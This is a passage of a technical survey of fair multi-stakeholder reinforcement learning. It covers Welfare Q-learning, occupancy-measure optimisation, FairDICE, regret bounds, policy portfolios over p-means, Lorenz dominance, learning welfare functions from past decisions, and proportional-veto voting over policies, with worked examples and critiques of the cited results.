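No method is likely to avoid this difficulty entirely. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising Nash welfare is computationally hard even when nothing is random and the planner knows everything. Their proof starts from the problem of sharing indivisible items among several people. The items come up one at a time, as the states of a decision process, and each action gives the current item to one person. The best policy then produces the allocation with the highest Nash welfare. Computer scientists already knew that, for some constant factor above 1, getting within that factor of the highest Nash welfare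 is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it in every case. The grid method is compatible with this result because it is fast only when the number of stakeholders is small and fixed.

Fan and colleagues therefore offer a faster method without such a guarantee, Welfare Q-learning. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It needs an environment to practise in, vector rewards and a welfare function W, and it keeps a table Q(s, a) of the future rewards that each stakeholder can expect after action a in state s. At each step the program does the following:

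1. It usually takes the action with the highest W(x + Q(s, a)), where x is what the stakeholders have received so far in the run. (Occasionally it tries a random action. The full version also discounts later rewards.)
2. It observes the reward vector r and the next state s'.
3. It finds the action in s' whose entry in the table has the highest welfare.
4. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r plus that entry, and adds r to x.

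The memory in the first step can matter a great deal. Suppose one of n people, chosen at random, gets a point, and the policy must then give a point to everyone except one person. A policy with memory can leave out the person who already has a point, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A stationary policy leaves out that person only one time in n, and otherwise someone ends with 0 and Nash welfare is 0, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

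However, the table stores only average future rewards, so the program cannot account for how much they vary. If one action leads to (10, 1) or (1, 10) with equal probability and another always leads to (4, 4), the table lists (5.5, 5.5) for the first. The program therefore chooses the first action, even though the second has higher expected welfare, which the program is meant to maximise.

Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges to a unique set of values, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. The convergence proof also seems doubtful near ties. It relies on each update bringing any two tables closer together. If one table lists (4, 1) and (1, 3.9) for the two actions in a state, and another lists (3.9, 1) and (1, 4), no entry differs by more than 0.1. But under Nash welfare the update uses (4, 1) from the first table and (1, 4) from the second, which differ by 3 in each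 entry.

Welfare Q-learning did well in two small simulations. In the first, a taxi on a grid carried passengers on several routes, each of which counted as a stakeholder. Welfare Q-learning reached the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested and the second-highest average return. The best fixed weights came last on Nash welfare because no weights led the taxi to serve every route. A simple rule that served each route for 227 steps before moving on came close to Welfare Q-learning. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew. In the second simulation, which involved gathering gold, gems and swords, the same kind of rule fell further behind. Raising the reward for swords to 50 made the fixed-we-weight method, which had neglected swords, collect them and ignore gems, while the mix gathered by Welfare Q-learning barely changed.

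### Welfare of expected returns: choosing visit frequencies

Welfare of expected returns is much easier to maximise, because the planner can choose how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. An occupancy measure q lists these frequencies. For a run of H steps, q_h(s, a) is the probability that at step h the policy is in state s and takes action a. A list of numbers is a valid occupancy measure if it meets three conditions:

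- No entry is negative.
- At the first step, the entries for each state add up to the probability of starting there.
- At every later step, the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the step before: Σ_a q_{h+1}(s', a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s' | s, a) q_h(s, a).

These are all linear equations and inequalities, so the valid measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. (A voting method covered later compares volumes inside it.) Each stakeholder's expected return is also linear in q:

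J_i(q) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) R_i(s, a)

The planner then maximises W(J_1(q), …, J_N(q)) over the polytope. If W is concave, the objective is concave in q, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and standard solvers can handle the problem. For egalitarian welfare, the problem is a linear programme that maximises v subject to every stakeholder's return being at least v. The planner recovers the policy from the solution by dividing q_h(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s at step h.

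*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025; a different Kim from the one cited earlier) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, with one state and one decision. Action 1 gives returns of (1, 4) and action 2 gives (3, 1). If the policy takes action 1 with probability q, the expected returns are 3 − 2q and 1 + 3q. Their product is highest at q = 7/12, where the returns are about (1.83, 2.75) and the Nash welfare is about 2.25. Always taking action 1 gives a Nash welfare of 2, and always taking action 2 gives about 1.73.

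The same example shows that even the right weights can fail to identify the best policy. At that policy, a small gain for a stakeholder counts in proportion to 1 divided by that stakeholder's return, which gives weights of about 0.545 and 0.364. If the planner fixes these weights and maximises the weighted sum, both actions score exactly 2, so every policy maximises the sum, including the one with a Nash welfare of 1.73.

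Randomisation also makes the hard problem of sharing out items easy here, because a 50% chance of an item counts as half an item, so the planner can in effect split everything. Kim and colleagues note that maximising Nash welfare with a single state resembles the Eisenberg–Gale programme, a classic way to compute a fair market allocation of divisible goods. The resulting policy may need to choose actions at random but doesn't need to remember past rewards, whereas the best policy for expected welfare has to remember them but never needs to randomise.

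### Learning while the policy runs

A planner who doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn them from experience, and the policies used in the meantime may serve people badly. Mandal and Gan measure this loss as regret, the total shortfall in welfare over T runs compared with using the best policy from the start. Each run has H steps, and there are S states, A actions and n stakeholders. They assume at first that the reward functions are known and lie between 0 and 1.

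The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past runs, with a margin of error. It then finds the combination of policy and transition probabilities within that margin that gives the highest welfare. It uses that policy for one run, updates its estimates and repeats. If the optimistic choice turns out badly, the run provides data on the part of the environment where the estimates were wrong. The planning step runs in a reasonable time for Nash and egalitarian welfare. For generalised Gini welfare, which weights stakeholders by rank, the time grows faster than exponentially with the number of stakeholders.

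The results are theoretical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are:

| Welfare function | Regret is at most | No method can always beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian or generalised Gini | H² S √(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash | n H^(n+1) S √(AT) | n (H/2)^n √(SAT) |

Regret grows with √T, so the average shortfall per run shrinks, but halving it takes about four times as many runs. The lower bound on regret for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders. With ten steps per run, the factor n(H/2)^n is 50 for two stakeholders and about 2.9 billion for 12.

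Mandal and Gan's lower bound doesn't imply that more stakeholders make it exponentially harder to get close to the best geometric mean, because they define Nash welfare as the product of the returns, without taking the nth root. With 12 stakeholders and ten steps, the product can be as large as 10^12. In the hard case behind the bound, failing to find one good action lowers every stakeholder's expected return by the same percentage. If that is 1%, the product for 12 stakeholders falls by about 11%, but the geometric mean falls by 1% however many stakeholders there are.

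The paper also considers stakeholders who care about their totals over all T runs. The relevant shortfall is then that of the stakeholder with the lowest total at the end, and a later run can offset a bad one. A second algorithm for this case works like a game in which one player picks policies and the other shifts weight towards stakeholders who are behind. Its regret bound is lower by a factor of H.

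### Learning from records of past decisions

In medicine or disaster relief, trying out unfinished policies on people may be unacceptable, and a planner may have only records of earlier decisions. FairDICE, the method of Kim and colleagues, learns a policy from such records without further experiments. Each record contains a state, an action, a vector of rewards and the next state. The user supplies a concave welfare function and a number β that controls how far the new policy may move from the recorded behaviour. This limit is necessary because estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the data.

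The method maximises welfare minus β times a measure of the distance between the new policy's occupancy measure and that of the data. It also learns one weight per stakeholder, which under Nash welfare is again 1 divided by that stakeholder's return. For each recorded decision, it computes the ratio of how often the new policy should make that decision to how often the old one did. In large problems, a neural network then learns to imitate the recorded decisions, and those with higher ratios count more in its training. In the two-action example, if the data contain action 1 in 70% of cases, the best probability for action 1 rises from about 58% to about 66%.

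Kim and colleagues prove that, with the distance penalty, fixing the weights at their learned values gives a problem with the same unique solution as the welfare problem. A planner could therefore also find the policy by trying many sets of weights, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of stakeholders, whereas FairDICE adds only one parameter per stakeholder.

The researchers trained the method on 300 runs of random movement in a maze with three goals, each counting as a stakeholder. Maximising the total return produced a total of 0.086 and a score of 0.5 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal. Maximising Nash welfare instead raised the index to 0.996 and lowered the total by about 5%, to 0.082. They also tested the method on simulated robots with goals such as speed and energy efficiency. On five tasks with two goals, its Nash welfare matched or beat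 the best result that three other methods achieved across 30 sets of weights. These tests show that the optimisation works, but competing goals for one robot are a simple stand-in for groups of people. The method also depends on the choice of β and the quality of the records.

### Adjusting a policy that is already trained

Retraining can take a lot of computation, and one trained policy may serve clients with different ideas of fairness. Siddique and colleagues adjust a trained policy's action probabilities during use, without retraining it. Their method needs a policy trained on the total reward, access to each stakeholder's rewards, and a welfare function. They use generalised Gini welfare.

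The first step is to run the old policy with some random actions mixed in, recording the accumulated rewards x at each step. The next is to train a second network, QFair, to predict how much each action will eventually add to welfare, given the state and x. During use, the program multiplies the old policy's probability for each action by exp(λ × QFair's score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the old policy is unchanged, and a larger λ gives fairness more influence.

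Siddique and colleagues prove that this form of adjustment is the best single improvement step for a given limit on how far the policy may move, but the resulting policy isn't necessarily close to the best possible one. The adjustment also targets a different measure from the one they argue for. QFair learns from the change in welfare at each step, and these changes add up to the welfare of the final totals in a run, so averaging over runs gives expected welfare. For generalised Gini welfare, the two measures agree if the stakeholders finish in the same order in every run, and otherwise expected welfare is lower.

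In a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, the adjusted policies had the highest population of the scarcer species and kept total reward competitive. The results were much weaker in two other simulations, which involved harvesting four crops and collecting three resources in a maze. These are the average returns for PPO, a widely used training algorithm:

| Policy | Crops: total | Crops: worst-off | Maze: total | Maze: worst-off |
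| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on total reward | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| The same policy, adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.22 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 | 280 | 57.05 |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that their method gives fair and efficient solutions. The adjusted policy had the highest total in both simulations, but the worst-off crop and resource still got almost nothing. This is probably because the method can only rescale what the old policy already does. If an action has a probability of 0.1%, multiplying its odds by seven still leaves the probability below 1%. QFair also learns from runs in which the old policy makes most of the decisions, so a first step towards a neglected crop may appear to have no benefit because the old policy would turn back.

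Training on welfare from the start wasn't reliable either. With the two other training algorithms tested, it left the worst-off crop at 0.00 and 0.05.

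## Choosing among welfare functions: small sets of policies and learned rules

A planner has to set p before training a policy on a p-mean, and the people in charge may not agree on it. A utilitarian wants p = 1, an egalitarian wants p as low as possible, and most officials have probably never compared p = −2 with p = −5. One solution is to compute a short list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every p. Another is to estimate p from decisions officials have already made.

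The running example, with A = (9, 1), B = (5, 4) and C = (4.2, 4.2), shows why a short list of policies can be enough. A utilitarian picks A, which has an average of 5, but B's average of 4.5 is 90% of that. An egalitarian picks C, which gives the worst-off group 4.2, but B gives it 4, about 95% as much. B also reaches at least 90% of the best score for every p in between. If each is willing to give up a tenth of what they want to maximise, they could therefore both accept B without settling their disagreement about principle. A and C are worse compromises, because A gives the worst-off group only 24% of what C gives it, and C has 84% of A's average.

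### Portfolios that cover every p

Kim and colleagues formalize this idea in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, the source of the simulated health and disaster cases described earlier. They call a set of policies an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, it contains a policy whose welfare is at least α times the best achievable for that p. The definition works for both expected welfare and welfare of expected returns. In the example, B alone is a 0.9-approximate portfolio.

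A planner can't check infinitely many values of p one by one, but very low values all behave alike. Suppose the worst-off of N groups gets m. For negative p, the p-mean is then at most m × N^(1/|p|), because the worst-off group alone supplies at least 1/N of the average inside the formula. That upper limit falls to m/α when p reaches

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

The best policy for p₀ also achieves at least α times the best possible score at every lower p. Its score at any lower p is at least what its worst-off group gets, which is at least α times its score at p₀. No other policy can exceed that p₀ score at a lower p, because p-means never rise as p falls. With α = 0.9, p₀ is about −6.6 for two groups and −23.6 for 12.

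The algorithm starts at p₀ and works upwards:

1. It finds the best policy for the current p and adds it to the portfolio.
2. It looks for a higher value b at which the best achievable welfare is at most 1/α times the policy's score at the current p. The policy's own score can only rise between the two values, so the policy is good enough for all of them.
3. It moves to b and repeats these steps until it reaches 1.

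The algorithm finds b by line search, starting with a lower limit a at the current p and an upper limit b at 1. As long as the policy's score at a is less than α times the best welfare at b, the algorithm tests the midpoint of a and b. If the score at a is at least √α times the best welfare at the midpoint, a moves up to the midpoint. Otherwise, b moves down to it. Using √α makes the test stricter than necessary, but it ensures that any search ending below p = 1 ends where the best achievable welfare is at least 1/√α times its starting value.

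This limits the size of the portfolio. The best achievable welfare can grow by a factor of at most κ between p₀ and 1, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, so the algorithm returns at most about 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α) policies. For κ = 10 and α = 0.9, that is about 45 policies, however many groups there are. The proof also works with a smaller ratio in place of κ, the best achievable average divided by the best achievable minimum. In the running example this ratio is 5/4.2, which lowers the limit to four policies.

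These are the portfolios that the algorithm returns when A, B and C are the only policies available:

| α | p₀ | Portfolio | Values of p at which it needs the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | −4.3 | B | 2 |
| 0.90 | −6.6 | B, A | 8 |
| 0.95 | −13.5 | C, B, A | 11 |

With α = 0.85, B is the best policy at p₀, where it scores about 4.36. The best score at p = 1 is 5, and 85% of that is 4.25, so a single comparison shows that B is enough for the whole range. With α = 0.9, B alone would still be enough, but the algorithm adds A because it compares B's score at the bottom of an interval with the best score at the top, and B reaches the required 4.5 only at p = 1. With α = 0.95, A and B would be enough, but the algorithm returns all three policies. The list it returns therefore meets the guarantee but can be longer than necessary.

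The algorithm may need another round of training for each value of p at which it has to find the best policy. Kim and colleagues show that the number of rounds grows roughly with (ln κ)² and barely increases with the number of groups. They also prove that the best policy for one p is close to the best for a nearby p, so each round can start from the policy from the previous round.

The paper offers a heuristic, without a guarantee, for planners who can run only a few rounds. It first finds the best policies for a low p and for p = 1. It then repeatedly checks, for each gap between neighbouring values of p, how well the policy from the lower end does at the upper end, and tries the midpoint of the worst gap. In the running example, the heuristic finds B at −6.6 and A at 1. The next four values it tries are about −2.8, −0.9, 0.05 and 0.5, and B is the best policy for all of them, so these four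 rounds find no new policy.

### Tests on taxis, disaster relief and health calls

Kim and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated problems. In the first, a taxi on a six-by-six grid served four routes, each counted as a stakeholder. The researchers trained the taxi's policies with Welfare Q-learning, the method from the previous section that tracks what each stakeholder has already received, and measured expected welfare. The other two tests used the welfare of expected returns.

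In the disaster test, an agency distributed aid among the 12 clusters of neighbourhoods over four rounds. If the aid covered a cluster's whole need, that need ended. Smaller amounts reduced the need with a probability of 70%, and otherwise the need grew. The researchers generated 10,000 candidate policies from six priorities, such as lowest income first or greatest need per person first, and random mixtures of them. For the health calls, they used 200 policies, each trained on a reward function that a language model had written.

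The ratios below are the lowest that each portfolio reached over a grid of values of p. The heuristic always used one optimisation per policy.

| Test | Policies | Main algorithm: ratio | Main algorithm: optimisations | Heuristic: ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.66 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 |
| Disaster | 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.885 |
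| Disaster | 3 | 0.937 | 19 | 0.921 |
| Disaster | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 |
| Health | 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 |
| Health | 5 | 0.994 | 30 | 0.982 |
| Health | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 |

Small portfolios were enough in all three tests. In the health test, a single policy reached at least 92% of the best welfare for every p on the grid, so people with very different views on equality could have shared it. Using seven policies instead of one added less than eight percentage points. The choice of policies mattered much more than their number, because seven policies picked at random from the 200 reached only 66.7%. Choosing the best policy for each of seven random values of p reached 95.3%.

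When each could return only one policy, the heuristic tied with the main algorithm in the taxi test and beat it in the other two. It probably did better in those two because it always starts from the p₀ for α = 0.9. The main algorithm returns a single policy only if α is low, which puts p₀ closer to zero. In the disaster test, the heuristic stayed at 0.921 as the number of policies rose from two to five, perhaps because it kept finding policies it already had, as in the running example.

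The taxi results were less regular. A portfolio of two policies reached 0.61, less than the 0.66 for one, and a portfolio of eight reached 0.87, although the researchers had asked for 0.9. They attributed the shortfall with eight to randomness in training. The guarantee assumes that the planner can find the best policy for any given p, which Welfare Q-learning is not guaranteed to do.

### What a ratio of 0.9 promises

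A ratio of 1.000 in the health test means that the portfolio matched the best of 200 existing policies. A policy outside that set might have been better for everyone. Because the set is fixed, finding the best policy for a new p takes only simple arithmetic once a simulation has estimated the returns from all 200, so the difference between 69 optimisations and seven hardly matters. The difference would matter if each optimisation required training a new policy, but the health and disaster tests don't cover that case.

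The theorem requires every reward to be positive, but in the taxi test most moves earn zero and an invalid pick-up or drop-off loses 10 points. In the health test, a week without listening earns zero. The proof probably still holds as long as every group's total return is positive, but it doesn't cover a problem with large penalties, such as the reservoir with its floods.

A planner could make all the returns positive by adding a constant, but this would weaken the guarantee. A percentage of the best welfare is meaningful only if zero welfare is meaningful. If the planner adds 100 to every return in the running example, B reaches 99.5% of the best average. Policy A, which originally gives group 2 a quarter of what the other policies give it, reaches about 97% of the best minimum. All three policies pass at α = 0.96, so the guarantee no longer distinguishes between them.

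The guarantee also covers only society's score, not any particular group's return. B scores within 10% of the best policy for every p, but group 1 gets 5 under B, 44% less than the 9 it gets under A.

Portfolios stay small partly because everyone agrees on the weights. If the groups have fixed but unequal weights, such as shares of the population, the method needs only a lower p₀. The difficulty comes when people disagree about the weights themselves. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, study portfolios for costs, which a planner wants to minimise. A portfolio that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the best for every weighted sum of N groups' costs may need up to

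N × (12 log(4Nu/ε) / ε)^(N−1)

solutions, where u is the largest ratio between two groups' costs under the same solution. At ε = 0.1, each extra group multiplies this limit by more than 500. They also show that exponential growth is unavoidable unless the problem has some special structure.

The same paper shows that O(log N / ε) solutions are enough when people disagree only about how much to favour the worst-off group. This bound for costs contains N in place of the κ in the bound for rewards, because the highest of N costs is at most N times the average, whereas the average of N rewards can exceed the lowest by any factor.

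A portfolio also covers only the welfare functions it was built for. *Provably Small Portfolios* gives an example in which two groups share a cost of 1. Every split is Pareto optimal, so the Pareto front is infinite. But a portfolio of two solutions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), contains an optimal solution for every weighted sum, because it is best to put the whole cost on the group with the lower weight. If the goal is instead to minimise the higher of the two costs, the best split is (0.5, 0.5), and the higher cost is twice as large under either solution in the portfolio.

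In *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023), the same three researchers identified a less obvious failure. They constructed a case with two solutions, one of which is always optimal when the objective is the sum of the k highest costs, whatever the value of k. Yet neither solution is close to optimal for some objectives that weight costs by rank, and the gap grows with the number of costs. Generalised Gini welfare also weights by rank, so a planner shouldn't assume that a portfolio for p-means will satisfy supporters of generalised Gini welfare. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, because B reaches at least 90% of the best generalised Gini score for every permitted set of weights.

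Someone still has to choose a policy from the portfolio. For the health programme, Kim and colleagues present a portfolio of three policies, with charts of how each affects women in different age and education brackets. Health workers can discuss these charts without knowing what a p-mean is, which seems better than debating p. But they still have to decide which women to favour, and the charts show only the groups that the researchers chose to plot.

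Gupta and colleagues have a similar aim for pharmacies in the United States, where closures have left some areas without one nearby. In Mississippi, 35% of small census areas have a Black majority, compared with 61% of those with poor pharmacy access. Their method recommends sites for new pharmacies and lets profitable ones subsidise loss-making ones up to a limit set by the planner. Officials then receive a portfolio of a few complete maps, so they can compare locations instead of formulas.

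### Discarding unfair policies without choosing a formula

A planner who doesn't want to commit to the p-means can use a weaker test, Lorenz dominance. Economists use it to compare distributions of income, and Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, brought it to policies with several reward functions. The planner sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest and adds them up step by step:

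L(x) = (x_(1), x_(1) + x_(2), …, x_(1) + … + x_(N))

The first entry is what the worst-off group gets, the second is what the two worst-off groups get together, and the last is the total. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. For example, (11, 11) Lorenz-dominates (12, 9) because their cumulative sums are (11, 22) and (9, 21). Neither vector Pareto-dominates the other.

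By a known theorem, one vector Lorenz-dominates another exactly when a planner can get from the second to the first through changes that harm nobody and transfers that narrow the gap between a better-off and a worse-off group. For example, (11, 11) Lorenz-dominates (12, 9), because transferring one point from group 1 to group 2 gives (11, 10), and an extra point for group 2 then gives (11, 11). The test therefore assumes that neither kind of step makes an outcome worse. Supporters of any p-mean with p of at most 1, or of generalised Gini welfare, accept this assumption, so they can all discard Lorenz-dominated policies before debating which welfare function to use.

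Keeping only Lorenz-optimal policies can remove nearly all of the Pareto-optimal return vectors. Suppose that rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 come up one at a time, and a policy gives each to one of two groups. There are 1,024 possible return vectors, and all are Pareto optimal because each adds up to 1,023. Only two are Lorenz-optimal, (511, 512) and (512, 511).

In the running example, however, the test removes nothing. The sums are (1, 10) for A, (4, 9) for B and (4.2, 8.4) for C, so each step towards equality raises the first entry and lowers the second. Perny and colleagues give a second example of this kind, in which the other group loses two points for each point the worse-off group gains. The number of Lorenz-optimal vectors in that example grows exponentially with the number of states. Lorenz dominance settles the rarely disputed cases in which greater equality does not lower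 the total.

Perny and colleagues therefore compute an approximation. A policy covers another if raising all its returns by a factor of 1 + ε would make it at least as good as the other for every group. If returns lie between 1 and 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a grid with 73 steps for each group is fine enough. That gives at most 5,329 cells for two groups, but more than 10^22 for 12. With the same range of returns and about the same precision, the portfolio algorithm for p-means produces at most about 146 policies for any number of groups, because it has to satisfy only one family of formulas.

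Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, let the planner adjust how strict the test is. They compare policies on a weighted mixture of the sorted returns and their running sums, with weight λ on the sorted returns. At λ = 0, this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1, the comparison ignores only which group gets which return, so (4, 2), sorted as (2, 4), beats (1, 3). As λ rises, the set of surviving policies can grow but not shrink, and it always stays within the Pareto front.

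Their learning method trains one neural network whose inputs are the current state and a target return for each group. The network learns to imitate recorded runs that came close to the best vectors found so far. Michailidis and colleagues used it to plan a new public transport line in simulations of Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city's grid cells into two to ten groups by house price, and a group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line served.

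In Xi'an, a version of the network that looked for Pareto-optimal policies ended with fewer than ten policies for up to three groups, but more than 60 for ten groups. With Lorenz dominance, the number stayed below ten throughout. The Lorenz version also did better for any number of groups on a measure that multiplies the total return by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With few groups, the Pareto version covered a wider range of trade-offs, as its design intends, but its coverage collapsed beyond seven groups. (Both networks had only 30,000 training steps. The sets are also those the networks found, and a short list may be missing good policies.)

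Lorenz dominance also keeps some very unequal policies. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (8, 0) remains alongside (3, 4) because its total is one point higher. They didn't want their network to imitate such policies, so they tried replacing the nearest surviving vector with a more balanced target. One version takes the run with the highest total and spreads that total evenly over the groups. With more than six groups, however, this version's list grew almost as long as the Pareto list. A second version, which uses the average of the surviving vectors as its target, kept the list short.

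Siddique and colleagues, in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, build a set of policies around generalised Gini welfare instead. One network takes the rank weights as an input, so a user can enter new weights after training and get a policy for them. They prove that for any such weights, some policy that maximises an ordinary weighted sum of the returns also maximises the Gini welfare. Existing methods for weighted sums can therefore be used, but the theorem holds only if policies can be randomised. The taxi in the previous section could achieve (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). With a weight of 0.9 on the worse-off neighbourhood, (1, 1) has the highest score, but it does not maximise any weighted sum. If the taxi may choose at random between the first two options, it can reach expected returns of (1.2, 1.2), and the theorem holds.

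Siddique and colleagues tested their methods in simulations of two endangered species, three kinds of resource and seven advertised products, where they had higher Gini welfare than three existing methods that learn sets of policies. The version that used randomisation and kept track of past rewards ended with about 15, 36 and 51 policies, respectively. Siddique and colleagues count a larger set as a success because it offers more variety, whereas Kim and colleagues want the set as small as possible. The better size depends on who uses the set, since a committee that has to read every policy would be better off with three, even if 51 may well benefit a program that can look up the right policy for any weights.

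### Inferring p from past decisions

Officials who have never heard of p may still have acted as if they had chosen a value for it. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi and colleagues ask whether a program can infer that value from the officials' decisions. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when health officials opened and closed schools, restaurants and gyms. Closing schools protected medically vulnerable people but harmed pupils and parents. If the officials were trying to maximise some welfare function, their decisions are evidence of which one.

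In the running example, an official with equal weights who chooses B over A and C must have a p between about −13 and 0.74. If she also once chose (5, 4) over (9, 2), her p must be below about 0.19. A choice narrows the range only if the ranking of the two options reverses somewhere within it.

Pardeshi and colleagues study two kinds of data. In one, the official gives each option a welfare score, and in the other, she only says which of two options is better. They also distinguish between cases where the program knows how much weight each of d people carries and cases where it has to learn that too. The number of examples needed grows with d as follows:

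| Data | Weights known | Weights unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare scores | Doesn't grow with d | d log d |
| Choices between two options | log d | d log d |

Learning p alone is easy in this sense because it is a single number. As p rises, the preferred option in any pair can change only a limited number of times, so a few well-chosen comparisons narrow down p. If the official picks the wrong option with probability ρ, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when ρ is 10% and 25 when it is 40%.

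These growth rates omit large constants. For 18 people with known weights, the bound for error-free choices guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the learned rule predicts the official's choices with accuracy within ten percentage points of the best possible rule's only after about 4.2 million comparisons. If the weights are unknown, the figure is about 300 million. Worst-case bounds of this type are usually far too pessimistic, but they don't guarantee that an official's few dozen recorded decisions are enough.

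The experiments used data from a US non-profit that passes on donated food. Earlier research had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, valued each possible destination for a donation. But the decisions were artificial. Pardeshi and colleagues picked a value of p and random weights, used them to generate welfare scores or choices, added noise, and checked whether their program could recover the original p and weights. The program tried a grid of values of p and adjusted the weights for each one.

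With welfare scores and p = 2.72, the estimates approached the true p as the data grew and the noise fell. With choices between pairs and p = −1.62, the program still learned to predict choices well, but its estimates of p varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p affects the program's errors less when p is negative, and the estimates did vary less when they repeated the test with p = 1.62. Both positive values are above 1, where a p-mean rewards inequality. The method is therefore probably least precise for officials who care most about the worst-off. This may matter little to the decision, because every p between −13 and 0.74 selects B in the running example, and a planner with only a rough estimate could compute a portfolio for that range alone.

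A more serious problem is that past decisions may have been unjust. A program that imitates an official who neglected a group will learn to do the same. Pardeshi and colleagues mention ethical concerns about imitation if the model is wrong, but argue that restricting the rule to weighted p-means, which satisfy reasonable axioms, reduces the risk. This restriction gives little protection when the program also learns the weights, because it can fit a biased record by giving the neglected group a weight of zero. If the weights are fixed as equal, the bias can instead distort the learned value of p, so that an official who chose A because she cared only about group 1 would look like a utilitarian.

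More data will separate the two explanations only if it includes decisions on which they differ. Suppose that one official has equal weights and p = 1, and another has p = 0 but gives group 1 a weight of 0.9. Both choose A over B and C. But given the options (1, 9) and (5, 4), the first official picks (1, 9) and the second picks (5, 4). If group 2 has never stood to gain the most, the data contains no such decision, and the program can't distinguish impartiality from favouritism.

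Using the method to examine past decisions seems safer than using it to make new ones. An official who learns that her past decisions fit a weight of 0.9 on one group can explain the weight, dispute the estimates of what each group received, or change course. A policy trained to imitate her would apply the same weight to the next decision without her reviewing it first.

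## Voting over policies when rewards cannot be compared

An official's past decisions can reveal her weights only if the returns she was weighing share a common scale, and often they don't. A planner can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate stakeholders' reward functions from their behaviour, but behaviour doesn't reveal the scale or zero point of those functions. Alamdari and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a policy as an election in which each stakeholder only has to rank the policies.

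Since even a small problem has far too many policies for an ordinary election, Alamdari and colleagues measure sets of policies by volume instead of counting them. Each policy corresponds to a point in the occupancy polytope, the set of all achievable visit frequencies. A stakeholder's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope that she likes no better than that policy:

rank_i(π) = volume of {q : J_i(q) ≤ J_i(π)} / volume of the whole polytope

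If a stakeholder's rank for a policy is 0.8, the policy is at least as good for her as 80% of all policies. Rescaling or shifting her rewards doesn't change the rank.

In the running example, a single decision has three actions, whose returns are A = (9, 1), B = (5, 4) and C = (4.2, 4.2). Every policy is a mixture of the three, so the polytope is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. For group 1, B is as good as a mixture of one-sixth A and five-sixths C, since both return 5. A straight line from B to that mixture cuts off the sixth of the triangle that group 1 likes less than B, so group 1's rank for B is 1/6. For group 2, the equivalent mixture is one-sixteenth A and fifteen-sixteenths C, and its rank for B is 15/16.

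| Policy | Returns | Group 1's rank | Group 2's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (9, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (5, 4) | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| C | (4.2, 4.2) | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of A, B and C | (6.07, 3.07) | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 25% A, 75% B | (6, 3.25) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

### The proportional veto core

Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981 for ordinary ballots. A coalition with x% of the voters can veto x% of the options. This means, for example, that a coalition with 60% of the voters blocks an option if all its members prefer the same 40% of the options to it. The core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

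If A, B and C are the only candidates, each group vetoes its last choice and only B survives. But *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers the same pair of opposite rankings under a stricter definition, in which the members of a coalition needn't agree on which options they prefer. The two voters together then also veto the middle candidate, so the core is empty.

Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, replaced the count of options with a volume. Their setting was federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. They proved that some option always survives if a coalition needs slightly more than its proportional share to block, by a margin ε. Alamdari and colleagues apply the result to policies, with this algorithm:

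1. The first stakeholder removes the policies she likes least, up to just under 1/n of the polytope's volume, where n is the number of stakeholders. Because returns are linear, this is a single flat cut, and a binary search finds where to make it.
2. Each of the others in turn removes the same volume from what is left.
3. The planner picks the remaining policy with the highest total return, which makes the choice Pareto optimal.

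No coalition can block a surviving policy. If all the members of a coalition prefer some set of policies to the survivor, none of them removed anything from that set, because each would have removed the survivor first. The members together removed roughly the coalition's share of the volume, so the preferred set must lie within the rest, which is too small for a veto.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the planner can estimate volumes. Exact volumes are hard to compute in many dimensions, but a randomised method by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan approximates them efficiently.

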